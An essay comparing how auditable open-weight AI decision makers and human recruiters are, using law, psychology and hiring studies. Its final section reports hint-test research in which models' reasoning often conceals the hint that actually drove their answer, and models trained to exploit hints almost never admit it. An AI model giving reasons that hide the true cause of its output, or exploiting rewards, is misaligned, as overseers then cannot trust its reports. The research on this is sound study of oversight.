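# Do open model weights make AI decision makers more auditable than humans?

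## The claim and what open weights contain

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the learned numbers that, together with the model's architecture, determine how it turns an input into output probabilities. Organisations can run such a model on their own machines and use it for tasks such as screening job applicants, assessing loan applications or checking benefit claims. When people make these decisions, outsiders have always had trouble finding out why a particular one went as it did. A recruiter can give a reason for a decision, but nobody can look inside the recruiter's mind to check whether that reason actually led to it. An open-weight model's weights are public, and some argue that this makes the model more auditable than a human. An audit here means an investigation by someone other than the decision maker into how and why decisions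 came about, based on evidence others can check.

### The claim

The argument is older than today's language models. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) points out that American law forbids discrimination in hiring, but that it is hard to prove. A manager accused of it may lie about their reasons or not know them, since people often construct their reasons after the event. Statistics are of limited help, because if a firm hired ten people in five years and twenty qualifications might have mattered, nobody can say which of the rejected candidates were "similarly qualified". The paper argues that discrimination is easier to detect when an algorithm makes the decision, because an investigator can examine how the algorithm was built and experiment on it, and neither is possible with a person. For any candidate, the investigator can change one feature,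 run the algorithm again and see whether the decision changes.

They accept that one has to run an algorithm to know what it will do, because reading the code is not enough. Their argument distinguishes two programs. The "screener" takes an applicant's characteristics and returns a score, such as a forecast of sales. The "trainer" is the procedure that produced the screener from past data. People chose its ingredients: which past workers to include, which outcome to predict, and which characteristics to offer as predictors. Once those choices are made, the trainer produces the screener mechanically. An investigator who has the records can therefore trace a gap between men's and women's scores to one of the choices, or to differences that existed before anyone applied. A third party could also repeat the training to check whether the firm had deliberately built a poor predictor.

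Kleinberg and colleagues say this holds only under certain conditions. The trainer, the screener and the training data must be fixed, stored objects that investigators can inspect, and the law would have to make firms keep them and hand them over. Without such safeguards, they warn, algorithms could make discrimination harder to detect than it is now.

Zerilli and colleagues, in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overrate the transparency of people. A judge or official who gives reasons does not disclose the mental process behind the decision, and may be mistaken about it, yet some proposals for regulation would require that kind of disclosure from machines. Zerilli and colleagues would rather require what people ask of officials, a short account at the level on which humans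 ordinarily justify what they do. This is an argument for equal treatment, and if it is right that people shouldn't demand to see a model's internal workings, publishing its weights would gain little. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, reply with two arguments for a double standard and describe two kinds of situation in which algorithms should meet the higher one.

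The boldest recent version of the claim, in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026), concerns government. Caputo's example is an examiner who refuses a disability claim. A court can review the examiner's written reasons, but no one can verify that they match what went on in the examiner's mind. AI systems, he writes, are "mechanistically inspectable in ways that human brains are not". If interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside neural networks) matures far enough, an overseer might be able to check whether a system had really considered an alternative that a member of the public proposed. Caputo calls this possibility speculative and grants that present techniques give limited insight into large models.

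Companies make a broader version of the case. Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (July 2026), whose signatories include Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, warns that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect" and holds that open weights let a wide community examine how models behave. Many of the signatories have a commercial stake in the answer. They are also concerned with security flaws and other faults of a model as a whole, and finding those is a different task from explaining why the model turned down one applicant.

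Together, these arguments make a strong case. A person's decision leaves behind the outcome, perhaps a note, and whatever the person says when asked. Anyone with a model's weights and the same input can repeat the calculation behind its decision, stop it partway, inspect it and alter it. They can also ask the model the same question a thousand times with little effort and without changing it.

Accountability depends heavily on the kind of algorithm, though. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also calls judges black boxes and algorithms more accountable, but it means simple public formulas that use a few additions and multiplications, with every factor and its weight visible. It opposes any use of black-box models in criminal justice. A large language model is very different from such a formula, even when every number in it is public.

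### How a language model reaches a decision

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers, which multiply and add them using the model's weights. Large models have hundreds of billions of weights. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time, first on an enormous quantity of text and then on examples and ratings of good answers. After training, the weights stay the same for every user and input unless somebody trains the model further.

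Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing a particular input. The computer normally discards them once the output is ready, but someone who has the weights and the exact input can compute them again. A file of weights therefore contains no record of decisions, though it can be used with the original input to recompute one. It also contains no rules that a person could read. A credit-scoring formula has an identifiable number that multiplies income, but how a language model treats a gap in someone's employment history depends on a great many weights at once, and those same weights affect much else that the model does.

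The last layer yields a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, which whoever runs the model can set. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text until the answer is complete. The higher the temperature, the more even the probabilities are. At a temperature of zero, the software by convention always takes the most probable token.

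Suppose Nadia Karim applies to a freight company for a job as operations coordinator. She has seven years' experience in logistics, a degree from a university abroad, and a fourteen-month employment gap that ended last spring. The company gives her application to a recruiter and, as a trial, to an open-weight language model running on its own servers. It instructs the model to write a short assessment ending with "advance" or "reject". Both reject her. The recruiter writes "not enough recent experience" in the file, and the model's three-sentence assessment gives much the same reason.

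Suppose that, at a temperature of 1, the model gave "reject" a probability of 62 per cent and "advance" 38 per cent for the last word. If the company had drawn that word a hundred times, Karim would have advanced in about 38 of them. At a temperature of 0.5 the split would have been 73 to 27, and at zero she would have been rejected every time. The software drew the words before the verdict in the same way, and each word affects the probabilities of those after it, so a different opening might have led to a different verdict.

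Kleinberg and colleagues wrote that someone with access to a screener need never be surprised by its decisions. When a model samples its text, this holds only for the probabilities of its decisions. The weights, input and settings determine how likely a rejection was, but a particular rejection may be partly due to chance in the sampling. A human recruiter might also have decided differently on another afternoon, but unlike the model, the recruiter can't be rerun to find out how often.

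### What a developer releases

How much of this an outsider can see depends on how the model is released. A hosted model, such as Anthropic's Claude or the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, gives users query access, meaning they can send inputs and receive outputs while the weights stay on servers that the developer or its partners control. An open-weight release also gives them weight access, meaning they can inspect and alter the weights and activations. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, that most leading models called "open source" are really open-weight, because the release leaves out the datasets and the training pipeline.

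A fully open model also comes with its training data and training code. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) is slightly less strict and accepts a detailed account of how the developer built the data in place of the data itself. To show what the extra material makes possible, it cites Olmo, a language model from the research institute Ai2. Researchers inserted new information into Olmo's training data and watched the model memorise or forget it, which nobody could have done with only the finished weights.

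| What an outsider gets | Hosted | Open-weight | Fully open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs for inputs of one's own choosing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weights | No | Yes | Yes |
| Activations for a known input | No | Yes, by running the model | Yes, by running the model |
| Training code | No | Usually not | Yes |
| Training data | No | Usually not | Yes |
| Instructions, settings and records behind a particular decision | No | No | No |

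The bottom row is the same in every column because that material belongs to whoever uses the model. In the invented case, the freight company wrote the instruction, set the temperature, and may or may not have kept a copy of the inputs and outputs. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) stresses that opacity is often deliberate, and that those responsible cite trade secrets or a fear that applicants will game the system. Publishing weights ends the developer's secrecy about one component, but the freight company can remain as secretive as before.

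An open-weight release meets only some of the conditions of the 2019 argument, because it includes the screener but leaves out most of the trainer. An investigator can rerun Karim's application without the gap but cannot check how the training data portray people with career breaks. The release also lacks a stated objective for hiring, which developers could not disclose because nobody chose one. In the hiring algorithm that Kleinberg and colleagues describe, somebody picked the target, such as revenue per salesperson, and a court can ask whether it was reasonable. By contrast, developers train a general language model to predict text and then to produce answers that score well with raters or on automatic tests. The closest thing to a measure of a good operations coordinator is the freight company's instruction.

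Open weights are therefore a different and weaker basis for the claim. The part of the 2019 argument about experiments still applies, but experiments with changed inputs need only query access. Having the weights ensures that no host can refuse the queries or withdraw the model. The part about construction mostly no longer applies. Open weights also let auditors inspect the computation itself, which Kleinberg and colleagues did not rely on, and the case for open weights in particular depends largely on how useful that inspection is.

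People often use open-weight models today for reasons other than auditing. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used a version of Z.AI's GLM-5.2 to investigate an intrusion into its systems in July 2026, after closed models had refused much of the work. Alex Gladstein, who helps activists use AI, writes in the Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* that running models locally lets dissidents keep their queries from companies and governments. According to the July letter, businesses gain lower costs and more control. The strongest models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, remain closed, so a firm that wants the most capable screener will have to rent one whose weights outsiders cannot see.

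### Four questions in one

"Why did it reject her?" can mean several questions, each needing different evidence. Karim herself probably wants to know whether she would have gone through without the fourteen-month gap, or with a degree from a local university. People who ask for an explanation usually want to know why one outcome occurred rather than another. The direct way to answer is to change the application and decide again, which is easy with a model and hardly possible with a recruiter who has already seen the file. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) proposes giving affected people a right to such tests and notes that they require no disclosure of a model's internals.

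Even if the tests show that the gap changed the verdict, they don't show why. The decision maker may have treated the gap as a sign of rusty skills or as a sign that the applicant had had a child, and removing it would change the verdict in either case. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that an algorithm with no access to an applicant's sex may still use a correlated proxy for it. Further tests on the input can narrow the possibilities, but direct evidence about the process would have to come from a model's activations or a recruiter's brain. Weight access could matter most here because it lets auditors examine the activations.

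A model's habits come from its data and training methods, much as a recruiter's come from training, earlier hires and the customs of the office. An investigator who has only the weights has the result of the model's training but little information about the data and methods that produced it.

The final question is whether the reasons were good. Inspecting the recruiter or the model can't settle whether a freight company may reject someone over a fourteen-month gap, because that depends on what the job requires and what employment law allows. Stewart separates "Why this decision?" from "Was it correct?" and observes that an applicant may understand a decision perfectly and still have no means of challenging it. A complete account of the model's computation might show exactly why it rejected Karim, but judging whether that reason was bad requires a standard from outside the model.

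### Audit and accountability

Evidence on any of these questions helps an audit. *Follow the Norm* (2026) describes auditability as the ability of external observers to reconstruct and assess how a system decides, and *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) ties a high level of it to complete and reliable audits. Accountability is a party's duty to answer for a decision and face consequences. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, analyses it as a relation to a forum, such as a regulator, a manager or an electorate. The forum can demand information from the party, discuss it with them and impose a sanction. He holds that there is no accountability without a sanction.

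An audit contributes the information and some of the material for discussion. By this measure, Manchanda and colleagues use the word loosely when they call a public formula more accountable than a judge because people can debate its accuracy and fairness. Nobody can penalise a formula or a file of weights, whereas the freight company can warn or dismiss its recruiter, and a court can question the recruiter under oath. Some person or organisation has to answer for the model's rejection of Karim, and reading the weights will not show whether that should be the company or the developer. Caputo treats comprehensibility as a precondition of accountability, and so asks both whether outsiders can understand the grounds for an official decision and whether they can identify who is responsible for it.

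An algorithm can be fully examined without its operator being held liable. Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions, including six against online platforms in which the algorithm came under full scrutiny. The claimants lost all six because Section 230, an American statute, gave the platforms immunity regardless of the evidence.

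## Finding out why a person decided

The recruiter's account of why Nadia Karim did not advance is useful only if the recruiter knows the reason and is willing to give it. Psychologists have argued for half a century about how well people know their own reasons. Courts and investigators have always had to allow for lying, and they have methods that do not depend on the decision maker's word.

### How well people know their own reasons

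The classic case against self-report is *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In one experiment, 52 passers-by looked at four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. In another experiment, 81 students memorised word pairs, some of which were meant to prompt a particular answer later. For example, "ocean-moon" was meant to make students think of Tide when they had to name a detergent. On average, the word pairs doubled the frequency of the intended answers, from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could still recall the word pairs, but they gave other reasons for their answers, such as that their mother used Tide or that they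 liked the box.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a choice by working out what would plausibly lead someone to make it, rather than by remembering how they made it. If this is right, people should be accurate when the real influence is obvious, and an outsider should be just as accurate.

Nisbett and Bellows tested both predictions on a decision much like Karim's. Women read a long file on an applicant for a job as a counsellor in a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five factors: whether the file described the applicant as attractive, whether it gave her superb academic credentials, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated her on four qualities and then said how far each factor had influenced each rating. Since different readers had seen different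 versions, the experimenters could compare these reports with the real effects. The correlation between reported and real effects was 0.94 for her intelligence, 0.14 for her sympathy, 0.11 for her flexibility and −0.31 for how much the readers liked her. Other people, who saw only a one-line description of each factor, guessed the effects about as well as the readers reported them.

On this view, a recruiter's explanation gives an investigator little more than a sensible stranger could have guessed. But Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that their studies could not show that people are never accurate about their own thinking.

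Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task*, got people to explain choices they had not made. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13 per cent) at the time, and no more than 26 per cent when swaps they reported only afterwards are included. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations just as detailed, emotional and confident as the genuine ones. Some participants praised features that only the rejected face had. A few gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, so some trace of it had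 survived. Johansson and colleagues named the effect choice blindness.

Both lines of research have met serious criticism. In *Unconscious influences on decision making*, Newell and Shanks (2014) argue that the experimenters in the stocking study asked shoppers about the wrong thing. People usually look along a row from left to right. A shopper might compare each pair with the one before and prefer the newer pair unless it is worse. Since the pairs are identical, she would end up with the last. She would have been judging quality throughout, so she would be right to give quality as her reason and to deny that she was going by position. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who sees flats on four successive days and takes the one seen on Thursday. Nobody would say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced that person. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) likewise argues that the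 experiment tested whether people know the causes of their mental processes, rather than whether they can observe the processes themselves.

That defence helps the shopper more than it helps an auditor. If a recruiter compared applications in the same way, an applicant might lose because her file was near the top of the pile. She would have a fair complaint even if the recruiter sincerely reported comparing candidates on quality.

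There is less support for the claim that outsiders can explain a person's decisions as well as the person can. Critics reanalysed the data on the counselling applicant with statistical tests they considered more suitable and found clear evidence that the readers had some access to their own thinking. Newell and Shanks also point to later experiments in which people explained their own responses better than observers could.

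Some people who appear choice-blind may notice the swap but be too polite to object. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on a computer with colour photographs, swapping 8 of 30 choices for each of 41 people. Participants objected to 56 per cent of the swaps at the time. After the experimenters told them about the swapping, they correctly identified 84 per cent of the swaps, including most of those they had let pass. Their pupils had widened at swapped pictures even when they didn't object. Of the ten people who never objected, nine said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment, and eight admitted inventing reasons for pictures they had not chosen.

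A second experiment, with 23 people and black-and-white faces, was closer to the original and gave a less clear result. Participants objected to 60 per cent of the swaps but could later identify only 29 per cent of those they had let pass. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the original experiment confirmed that participants were not simply afraid to speak up. The dispute matters for theories of the mind, but much less for an audit. Whether the participants were fooled or playing along, they gave fluent reasons for a decision they had not made, and listeners could not tell from the explanations that the decision was not theirs.

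The strongest evidence in favour of self-knowledge comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Their participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films, each described in a table of nine attributes such as size or quality of plot. A standard model of such choices gives each option a value:

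V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

Here x₁ to x₉ are the option's scores on the nine attributes, and w₁ to w₉ are the weights the person gives them. The researchers estimated the weights from each participant's choices, allowing for common shortcuts such as deciding on one attribute alone, and compared them with the weights the participant reported. The correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted an average of 0.44 for homes. About half of the participants in the home studies used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but without them the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82.

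Morris and colleagues also paid other people to study a participant's choices and infer how much weight the participant gave each attribute. These observers did clearly worse than the participants, which is evidence against the idea that people explain their own choices as a stranger would. Participants were less good at saying how they had combined the attributes. Between 35 and 47 per cent identified their whole method correctly, compared with about 17 per cent expected from guessing. Accuracy also ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the traits the researchers measured predicted it.

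The setting was favourable because the attributes stood in a table, little was at stake, and participants had instructions to pay attention to how they were choosing. In *Parental rights or parental wrongs* (2024), parents choosing schools had less insight into their own choices. The weights implied by their choices correlated at 0.39 on average with the importance they reported, and 16 per cent of their choices would have been different had they followed the weights they stated. Morris and colleagues warn that people choosing between other people may prefer not to know about their own prejudices, or not to admit them. The hiring experiments in *Age-Based Hiring Discrimination as a Function of Equity Norms and Self-Perceived Objectivity* (2014) give some support to that worry. Reminders of non-discrimination rules, or of one's own objectivity, either increased discrimination or left it unchanged,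 and the decision makers misjudged the effect.

So the recruiter probably knows roughly how much recent experience counts in their decisions across many applications, but that does not settle how they decided on a single one. The recruiter is less reliable on whether a foreign degree made the whole application look weaker, because few people would give that as a reason or be comfortable finding it in themselves.

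Delay makes it even harder to find out why a person decided. Sawa, Cremer and colleagues (2026), in *'I would not have done that'*, ran game-like experiments with 500 people and found that they selectively forgot their unsuccessful guesses within minutes. When participants reconstructed a past decision, they mixed what they remembered with what they thought they would have decided then and what they would decide now. A recruiter facing a complaint months later has had far more time to forget and reconstruct, and has a strong reason to remember the decision as careful.

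Sometimes the recruiter knows the reason but doesn't disclose it. *The Discriminatory Potential of Modern Recruitment Trends* (2021), which studied recruitment in Germany, found that managers told recruiters which kinds of candidate they did not want. The recruiters knew these preferences were illegal and felt obliged to keep them strictly confidential. Other recruiters excluded people based on guesses about what the manager would like. Recruiters also placed great value on a CV without gaps. Karim might therefore have been rejected because of a manager who never saw her application.

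### Records, comparisons and questioning

Investigators look first for evidence that existed before anyone complained. Emails, messages, drafts of the job description and notes on other candidates can show what people cared about when they had no reason to defend themselves. The dates matter as much as the words, because a note added after a complaint is less trustworthy than one written when the decision was made. An applicant rarely has these records, so she needs a court or regulator that can compel the company to produce them, and the company must have kept them.

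A stated reason also gives investigators something to test. If the recruiter rejects one person for lack of recent experience, others with equally old experience should have been rejected too. The US Supreme Court built this comparison into employment law in *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973). After the aircraft maker laid off Percy Green, a Black mechanic, he took part in a protest that blocked the roads to its plant. The company cited the protest when it refused to rehire him. The Court said it would be especially relevant whether the company had kept or rehired white employees who had done something comparably serious. Under the procedure the case established, the claimant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the employer gives a lawful reason, and the claimant may then try to show that this reason is a pretext.

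A court can reject an employer's stated reason without learning the real one. In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), the trial judge disbelieved an employer's reasons for dismissing a Black supervisor, but thought the motive could just as easily have been personal dislike as race. The Supreme Court held that a court may infer discrimination from a false explanation but does not have to.

Cross-examination can expose a false explanation by pressing for detail. A lawyer might ask the recruiter what "recent" meant, who set that standard, and why another applicant with a longer gap got an interview. A liar has to keep the answers consistent with one another and with documents the lawyer may already have. The method works much less well on someone who sincerely believes a mistaken explanation, because they have nothing to hide and may stay confident throughout. The psychological experiments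 suggest such people are not rare.

### Patterns and matched applications

A thousand decisions can reveal much more than a single one. If a company advances 30 per cent of applicants with local degrees and 15 per cent of those with foreign ones, the gap needs explaining. But Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a disparity in hiring is not enough to show discrimination, because the groups may differ in something relevant to the job. Analysts can adjust for differences that appear in the files, such as years of experience, but not for those nobody recorded, such as how well an applicant spoke on the telephone.

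Economists avoid this difficulty with correspondence studies, in which they send employers fictitious applications and randomly choose which ones carry a certain characteristic. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago with about 5,000 résumés, giving each a name common among either white or Black Americans. Employers called back 9.65 per cent of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45 per cent of those with Black-sounding names. Because the researchers assigned the names at random, differences in qualifications could not account for the gap.

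*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) used the method on a scale large enough to compare companies. The researchers sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest employers in the United States. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points, but companies differed widely, and the worst fifth accounted for nearly half of the replies that Black applicants lost. The researchers identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using a statistical procedure that kept the expected share of mistaken identifications to 5 per cent. The average gap between men and women was not significant, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

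This is strong evidence that employers discriminate, better than anything an interview could supply, but it doesn't show who lost a job because of discrimination. In the 2004 study, 8.4 per cent of employers called back more applicants with white-sounding names, but 3.5 per cent called back more with Black-sounding names. Each employer had received several different résumés, and some of the differences in callbacks must have come from the résumés or from luck, so nobody can tell which of the 8.4 per cent were swayed by a name.

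The callback rates do set limits on how often the name was decisive. Let p_w be the callback rate for white-sounding names and p_b the rate for Black-sounding ones. Suppose first that a Black-sounding name never helped anyone. Then, among applicants with Black-sounding names whom employers did not call, the share who would have had a call under a white-sounding name is:

(p_w − p_b) / (1 − p_b) = (0.0965 − 0.0645) / (1 − 0.0645) ≈ 3.4 per cent

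If some employers favoured Black-sounding names, the share could be higher, but it cannot exceed p_w / (1 − p_b), or about 10.3 per cent. Most applicants heard nothing, whatever their names. An applicant with a Black-sounding name who got no call from these employers would therefore be right that they discriminated as a group, but on these figures alone, her name probably did not cause her own rejection. Other evidence about her case could change that conclusion, but a correspondence study doesn't collect it.

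These studies measure only employers' first replies, not interviews or offers. A name can suggest social class as well as race, so the method shows that the name mattered but doesn't fully show what employers inferred from it. It also tests how an employer treats new applications now and cannot examine a decision already made. The same design is much easier to run on a model, since testing human employers requires many vacancies.

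In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the US Supreme Court had to decide whether a statistical pattern could prove discrimination in a single case. Warren McCleskey, a Black man sentenced to death in Georgia for killing a white police officer, relied on a study of more than 2,000 murder cases. After the researchers adjusted for dozens of other factors, the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high when the victim was white. The Court assumed the study was sound but ruled against McCleskey by five votes to four, because he had not proved that anyone in his own case acted with a discriminatory purpose. The dissenters thought such a strong pattern created an unacceptable risk that race had affected the sentence, and they would have decided the case on that basis. The justices disagreed about how much certainty the law should require, which statistics could not settle.

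### When the law forbids the question

Some human decisions are hard to investigate because the law protects the people who made them from questioning. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Secretary of Agriculture had set maximum fees for agents at the Kansas City stockyards, and a trial court let the agents' lawyers question him at length about how he had done it, including how he had studied the record and whom he had consulted. The Supreme Court held that he should not have been questioned this way. It reasoned that nobody may question judges about how they reached a judgment, and that the administrative process deserved the same respect. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Court allowed challengers to question officials who had made formal findings about their thinking, but only after a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour.

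Jurors have even firmer protection. Under Rule 606(b) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, when someone challenges a verdict, a juror may not testify about what the jurors said in deliberations, what influenced anyone's vote, or how any juror reasoned. Jurors may testify about outside information that improperly reached the jury, outside pressure on a juror, or a mistake in filling in the verdict form. The rule protects frank discussion in the jury room and stops losing parties from pursuing jurors to try to overturn the verdict. In *Peña-Rodriguez v. Colorado* (2017), two jurors had reported that a third thought the defendant guilty because he was Mexican. The Supreme Court added an exception for a juror's clear statement that racial bias had moved him to convict, but the exception does not cover bias that a juror keeps to himself.

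Human decisions are opaque partly because of how minds work and partly because of these rules, which lawmakers and judges adopted because they valued finality and candour more than a full explanation. A legislature could restrict inquiry into a model's decisions in the same way, or lift the restrictions for officials.

Courts can still expose a false reason despite this protection. In March 2018 Wilbur Ross, the US Secretary of Commerce, announced that the 2020 census would ask about citizenship. He said he was granting a Justice Department request for data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. States and advocacy groups sued, and the government had to hand over emails and other internal records. These showed that Ross had wanted the question since soon after taking office, that his staff had looked for another agency to request it, and that the Justice Department had made its request only after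 the Commerce Department approached it.

In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) the Supreme Court concluded, by five votes to four, that the voting-rights explanation "seems to have been contrived", and it sent the decision back to the department. The administration then dropped the citizenship question. Ross never testified, because the Court had blocked his deposition the year before. The documents were enough to discredit the reason he gave, and the Court did not need to determine his real one. This result depended on officials who wrote things down, plaintiffs who could afford a major lawsuit, and courts that were willing to order disclosure beyond the file the department first produced.

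### What this would settle about the recruiter

No special rule protects a private recruiter from questions. Suppose Karim sues and obtains the company's files. The note, "not enough recent experience", dates from the day of the rejection, so nobody made it up for the lawsuit. The files also include an email that the operations manager sent the recruiter two weeks before the rejection, asking for "someone who knows the local market". In the same month, the recruiter advanced two applicants with local degrees who had been out of work for more than a year.

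This would be a good case. The two other applicants make it hard to believe that the gap alone ruled Karim out, and the email suggests another explanation. But the manager may have meant knowledge of local hauliers, which the job might require, and the other two may both have had something that Karim lacked. Under cross-examination, the recruiter could say that they had managed larger teams. If the files confirm this, it may be the real reason or one the recruiter thought of only while preparing to testify, and the recruiter may not know which.

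If the recruiter had screened several hundred people, including a fair number with foreign degrees, a statistical comparison could show that the recruiter tended to pass over those applicants, which would make Karim's account more likely. Matched applications could test the gap and the degree separately, but Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 750 applications per company on average, and a freight company that hires one coordinator a year would get suspicious long before it received that many. A handful of fictitious candidates could reveal only a very large effect.

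With luck, an investigation could establish whether the recruiter applied the stated standard to other people, whether a manager had asked for a certain kind of candidate, and whether the company generally passes over people with foreign degrees. It could not show directly whether Karim would have advanced without the gap. A colleague who had never seen her file could assess a copy without the gap, but that would test the colleague's judgment rather than the recruiter's. The investigation also could not show how the recruiter interpreted the gap, unless the recruiter had told someone at the time or admitted it later.

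A court could still decide the case. In an American civil trial, Karim would only have to persuade the court that discrimination was more likely than not, and judges and juries often reach that conclusion from emails, comparisons and a witness whose answers keep changing.

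## The reasons a model gives for its decision

The model that rejected Nadia Karim also produced a reason. Before its verdict, it generated a three-sentence assessment that cited her lack of recent experience. Researchers call reasoning text generated before an answer a chain of thought. An auditor needs to know whether this text is faithful, meaning that it names what actually drove the output, because readers can easily mistake an explanation that merely sounds right for a record of how the model reached its decision.

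### Why reasoning text can leave out the cause

A model generates each token from the text before it, so once its assessment mentions a fourteen-month gap, those words help determine the verdict. The recruiter's note can't have influenced the decision if the recruiter wrote it afterwards. Developers now train "reasoning models" to write hundreds or thousands of tokens before answering, and on hard problems these models often need the written steps to get the answer right.

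But the verdict also depends directly on the application. The foreign degree is still in the text the model is processing when the software computes the probabilities for the last word, so it can make "reject" more likely even if no sentence in the assessment mentions it. The degree may also have influenced the assessment, by making a remark about the gap more likely than one about seven years in logistics, but the assessment could read the same whether or not it did.

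*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) attributes such omissions partly to how these models work. A model carries out many computations at once, and several of them may lead to the same answer, but a line of reasoning can describe only one. In one experiment, researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's reasoning about the square root of 144, and the model still answered 12. Models also sometimes correct a mistake without mentioning the change. For example, a model might calculate the longest side of a triangle as 16 and later use the correct figure of 13. Some models solve more problems when they can write meaningless filler, such as dots, before answering, so part of the benefit of reasoning in text may come from the extra computation, regardless of what the words mean.

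Barez and colleagues ask that each step in the text affect the conclusion, that the conclusion depend on the reasoning, and that the text include every important cause. They don't expect it to record every multiplication. The first two conditions are probably hard to meet in hiring. The freight company could have asked for a verdict without an assessment and got one, so the model may not have needed the written reasons.

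### The hint test

Researchers seldom know the true cause of a model's answer, so they plant one. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. Then they ask again with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, they take the hint to have influenced it and check whether the reasoning acknowledges this. The result is a simple ratio:

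acknowledgement rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers

The best-known study of this kind is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). As Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me*, it found that when the models used a hint, their reasoning mentioned it 25 per cent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, and that the reasoning tended to be longer when it left out the hint. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, their reasoning acknowledged this less than 2 per cent of the time.

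Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases with written hints, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was not consistently higher for larger models. The reasoning acknowledged 79 per cent of the hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 36 per cent of the hints that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation.

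These percentages depend heavily on how the reasoning is judged. Young's main judge, another language model, assessed whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second method searched for telltale phrases, then used a panel of models to judge only the remaining cases. It put the overall rate at 82.6 per cent, and for one model, Qwen3.5-27B, it gave 98.9 per cent where the main judge gave 68.3. A human auditor would also find it hard to say whether reasoning has disclosed the influence if it mentions the professor's view, states an intention to solve the problem independently and then reaches the professor's answer.

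DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's test, almost double its earlier result. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge was more generous and that the hosted model may have changed since the earlier test. The rate therefore applies to particular hints and a particular judge, and is not a general measure of the model's honesty.

Chance can also distort the result, since a model may switch to the hinted option for other reasons. *CRoS* (2026), which proposes a training method meant to make reasoning more faithful, tries to limit this. It uses open-ended questions, where a model is unlikely to give the hinted answer by chance, and counts only the questions the model answered correctly without the hint.

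*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to how organisations use models. It tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6, on questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. The cue was the user's leaning, for example liberal or conservative. It was either stated outright in a summary or left for the model to infer from raw material such as emails or browsing history. It appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a software tool, as when a model looks something up. The results include only cases in which the same model had taken no firm side without the cue.

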